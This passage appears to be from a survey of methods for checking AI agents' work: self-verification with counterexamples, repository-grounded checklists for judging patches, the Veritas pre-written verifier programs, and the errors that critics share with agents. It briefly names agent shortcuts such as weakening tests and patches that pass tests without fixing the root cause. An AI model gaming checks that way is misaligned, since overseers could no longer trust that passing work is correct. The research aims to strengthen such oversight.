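The same system can check an agent's claims during an attempt and return any counterexample it finds. In this experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna was the agent and also filled every checking role. The tasks came from FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Terminal-Bench and CyberGym. In CyberGym, the agent has to find an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version.

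| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With checks | Solved only with checks | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent at first gave the same wrong answer with and without the checks. The answer differed from the correct value by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The verifier disproved it using algebra, and the agent then found the right answer. A model can therefore catch its own mistake if the check uses a different method from the original solution.

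These results are more useful to a developer than the selection test because ties don't affect them. However, each agent attempted each task only once, and the checks increased the running time about tenfold. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the system also sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a certificate. An agent that had to keep working for as long without the checks might have solved some of the same additional tasks.

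### Checklists written from the repository

Running code requires a working environment, which can take a lot of work to set up for each software project. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) therefore use an agent to explore the repository and write a checklist, or *rubric*, before judging any patches. The checklist covers the scope of the change, the requirements in the issue, shortcuts such as weakened tests, and how the code is likely to behave when run. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3.

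A judge then reads the issue, the checklist and a patch, and marks each item as met or not met. The patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets. The judge does not see the agent's trajectory or run any code.

Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI tested the method on SWE-bench Verified with 16 patches per task from each of two Qwen models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists and GPT-5 applied them. The row without repository access is calculated from the drops they report.

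| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge without a checklist | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist, no repository access | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Checklist, repository access | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The full method captured 63% of the headroom for Qwen3-32B and 56% for Qwen3-Coder, but a judge without a checklist captured 50% and 41%. The advantage over that judge depended entirely on repository access for Qwen3-32B, while repository access contributed only 1.4 of the 4.0 points for Qwen3-Coder. Tests written by an agent did worse than the judge that ran nothing, so executing a check doesn't guarantee that it is good. Raghavendra and colleagues say such tests have to run properly and also separate good patches from bad ones.

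Exploring the repository makes the checklist more specific, but can also make it too narrow. One checklist required the patch to add a `visit_Compare` method to a particular class. This requirement is easier to check than a general instruction to change the right part of the parser, but a correct patch that solves the problem elsewhere could fail it.

*Agentic Rubrics* (2026), a summary by the same researchers on Scale AI's website, argues that checklists are often right when they disagree with the tests. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist, GPT-5 judged 54% of the checklist's objections useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% to be of little use. But GPT-5 had also applied the checklists, so it was not an independent judge.

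The quality of the checklist depends heavily on the model that writes it. With GPT-5 as the judge, checklists written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised Qwen3-Coder's result from 39.6% to about 54%, while checklists Qwen3-Coder wrote for its own patches raised it to only about 45%.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested a similar method on 7,291 patches from fifteen systems. A patch that passed the tests had an average probability of 0.826 of scoring higher than a failing patch for the same issue. But 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch. Passing patches scored an average of 0.480 higher than failing ones for the weakest system, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest.

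Strong systems may fail by smaller margins, which would partly justify the high scores for their failures. But about 70% of the strongest system's failing patches passed none of the tests the fix was supposed to make pass. Another possible reason for the high scores is that the checklists omitted what those patches got wrong.

Gerek and colleagues then measured how much the choice of requirements affects the ranking of patches. When a judge applied the same checklist again, the rank correlation was 0.96. With a newly written checklist for the same task, it fell to between 0.73 and 0.75. Repeating the judging without regenerating the checklist would therefore make the rankings look more reliable than they are.

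### Verifiers written before any attempt exists

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) generates a checking program from the task and its starting environment before any agent has tried the task, so the program's author can't adapt the requirements to an attempt. It gives an ordinary coding agent a list of the evidence the program will receive, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airline service, and nine principles for writing checks. If the final state can settle whether a requirement was met, the record of the agent's attempt can't override it.

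In one customer-service task, a program written by the ordinary coding agent accepted an attempt because the customer's date of birth appeared in the conversation. The program written with Veritas rejected the same attempt because the database contained no record of an identity check.

Zhang and colleagues use Cohen's κ to measure agreement with each benchmark's official verdict. Like Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, κ counts only agreement beyond chance. A missing verdict counts as wrong. The table compares Veritas with the best of seven general-purpose *harnesses* (the software that lets a model act as an agent), all using GLM-5.2.

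| Benchmark | Best other harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (research tasks) | 0.474 | 0.548 |

The advantage held for two of three other model families. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat the model developer's own harness on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex harness beat Veritas on the three benchmarks with enough programs to compare.

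Many of the errors were rejections of correct work, the opposite of agreement bias. On Terminal-Bench, the programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. More instructions can make this worse. On τ²-bench, an ordinary coding agent without the nine principles, the rule library or the evidence list reached a κ of 0.563. With all three, κ was 0.787, but with only the rule library and the evidence list it was 0.250, as the agent added checks that correct attempts failed.

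The tests may overstate how well Veritas works, for two reasons. First, most of the attempts were artificial, such as an empty attempt or a reference solution with one file damaged, and real failures may be harder to detect. Second, the airline and banking rules came from τ²-bench, although the airline rules excluded the tasks used for evaluation. A developer in a new field would have to find or write such rules. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether programs with higher agreement help agents solve more tasks.

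### What direct checks remove and what they leave

Direct checks reduce agreement bias because the critic no longer has to rely on the agent's statement that it saved a file or cancelled a booking. They also leave less room for self-preference, since a program gives the same output whichever model produced the work. Some self-preference could remain where a model reviews the evidence or applies a checklist. Critics also still need the record of the agent's actions to check some requirements. A database can show that a refund was issued, but perhaps not that the agent asked the customer first.

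Shared errors are harder to remove because a model still chooses the requirements and the tests. A critic that makes the same mistake as the agent about row order could run both queries and still accept the wrong one, and its evidence would look conclusive.

Suppose an agent fails 100 times, 60 times through slips such as an unsaved file and 40 times because it overlooked a requirement. A critic catches 90% of the slips but overlooks the same requirement in half of the other cases, so it accepts 26 failures, 6 from slips and 20 from overlooked requirements. Catching every slip would reduce the total to 20. If a different model wrote the requirements and overlooked the same one in only a quarter of those cases, the total would fall from 26 to 16.

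Writing the requirements without seeing the agent's work helps, but only partly. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs and kept faulty ones that failed no more than half of the reference tests. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote before any code. The faulty code had evidently influenced the later tests, but even the tests written first missed three quarters of the faults. The study deliberately used faults that were hard to expose, so the share missed would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

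*Coding Triangle* (2025) suggests that the expected answers are a bigger problem than the choice of inputs. When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs of their tests, the tests overstated their programs' accuracy by up to 40%. When the models generated random inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the tests overstated accuracy by at most 5%. A reliable reference, such as the original slow query, can therefore prevent many errors a model would make in working out the right answer itself.

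A developer can also have a person review the requirements before the agent starts. The checklists that Gerek and colleagues generated had a median of ten items, which is far less to read than a trajectory. Someone who knows how the query's output will be used could see at once that the list has no requirement for row order.
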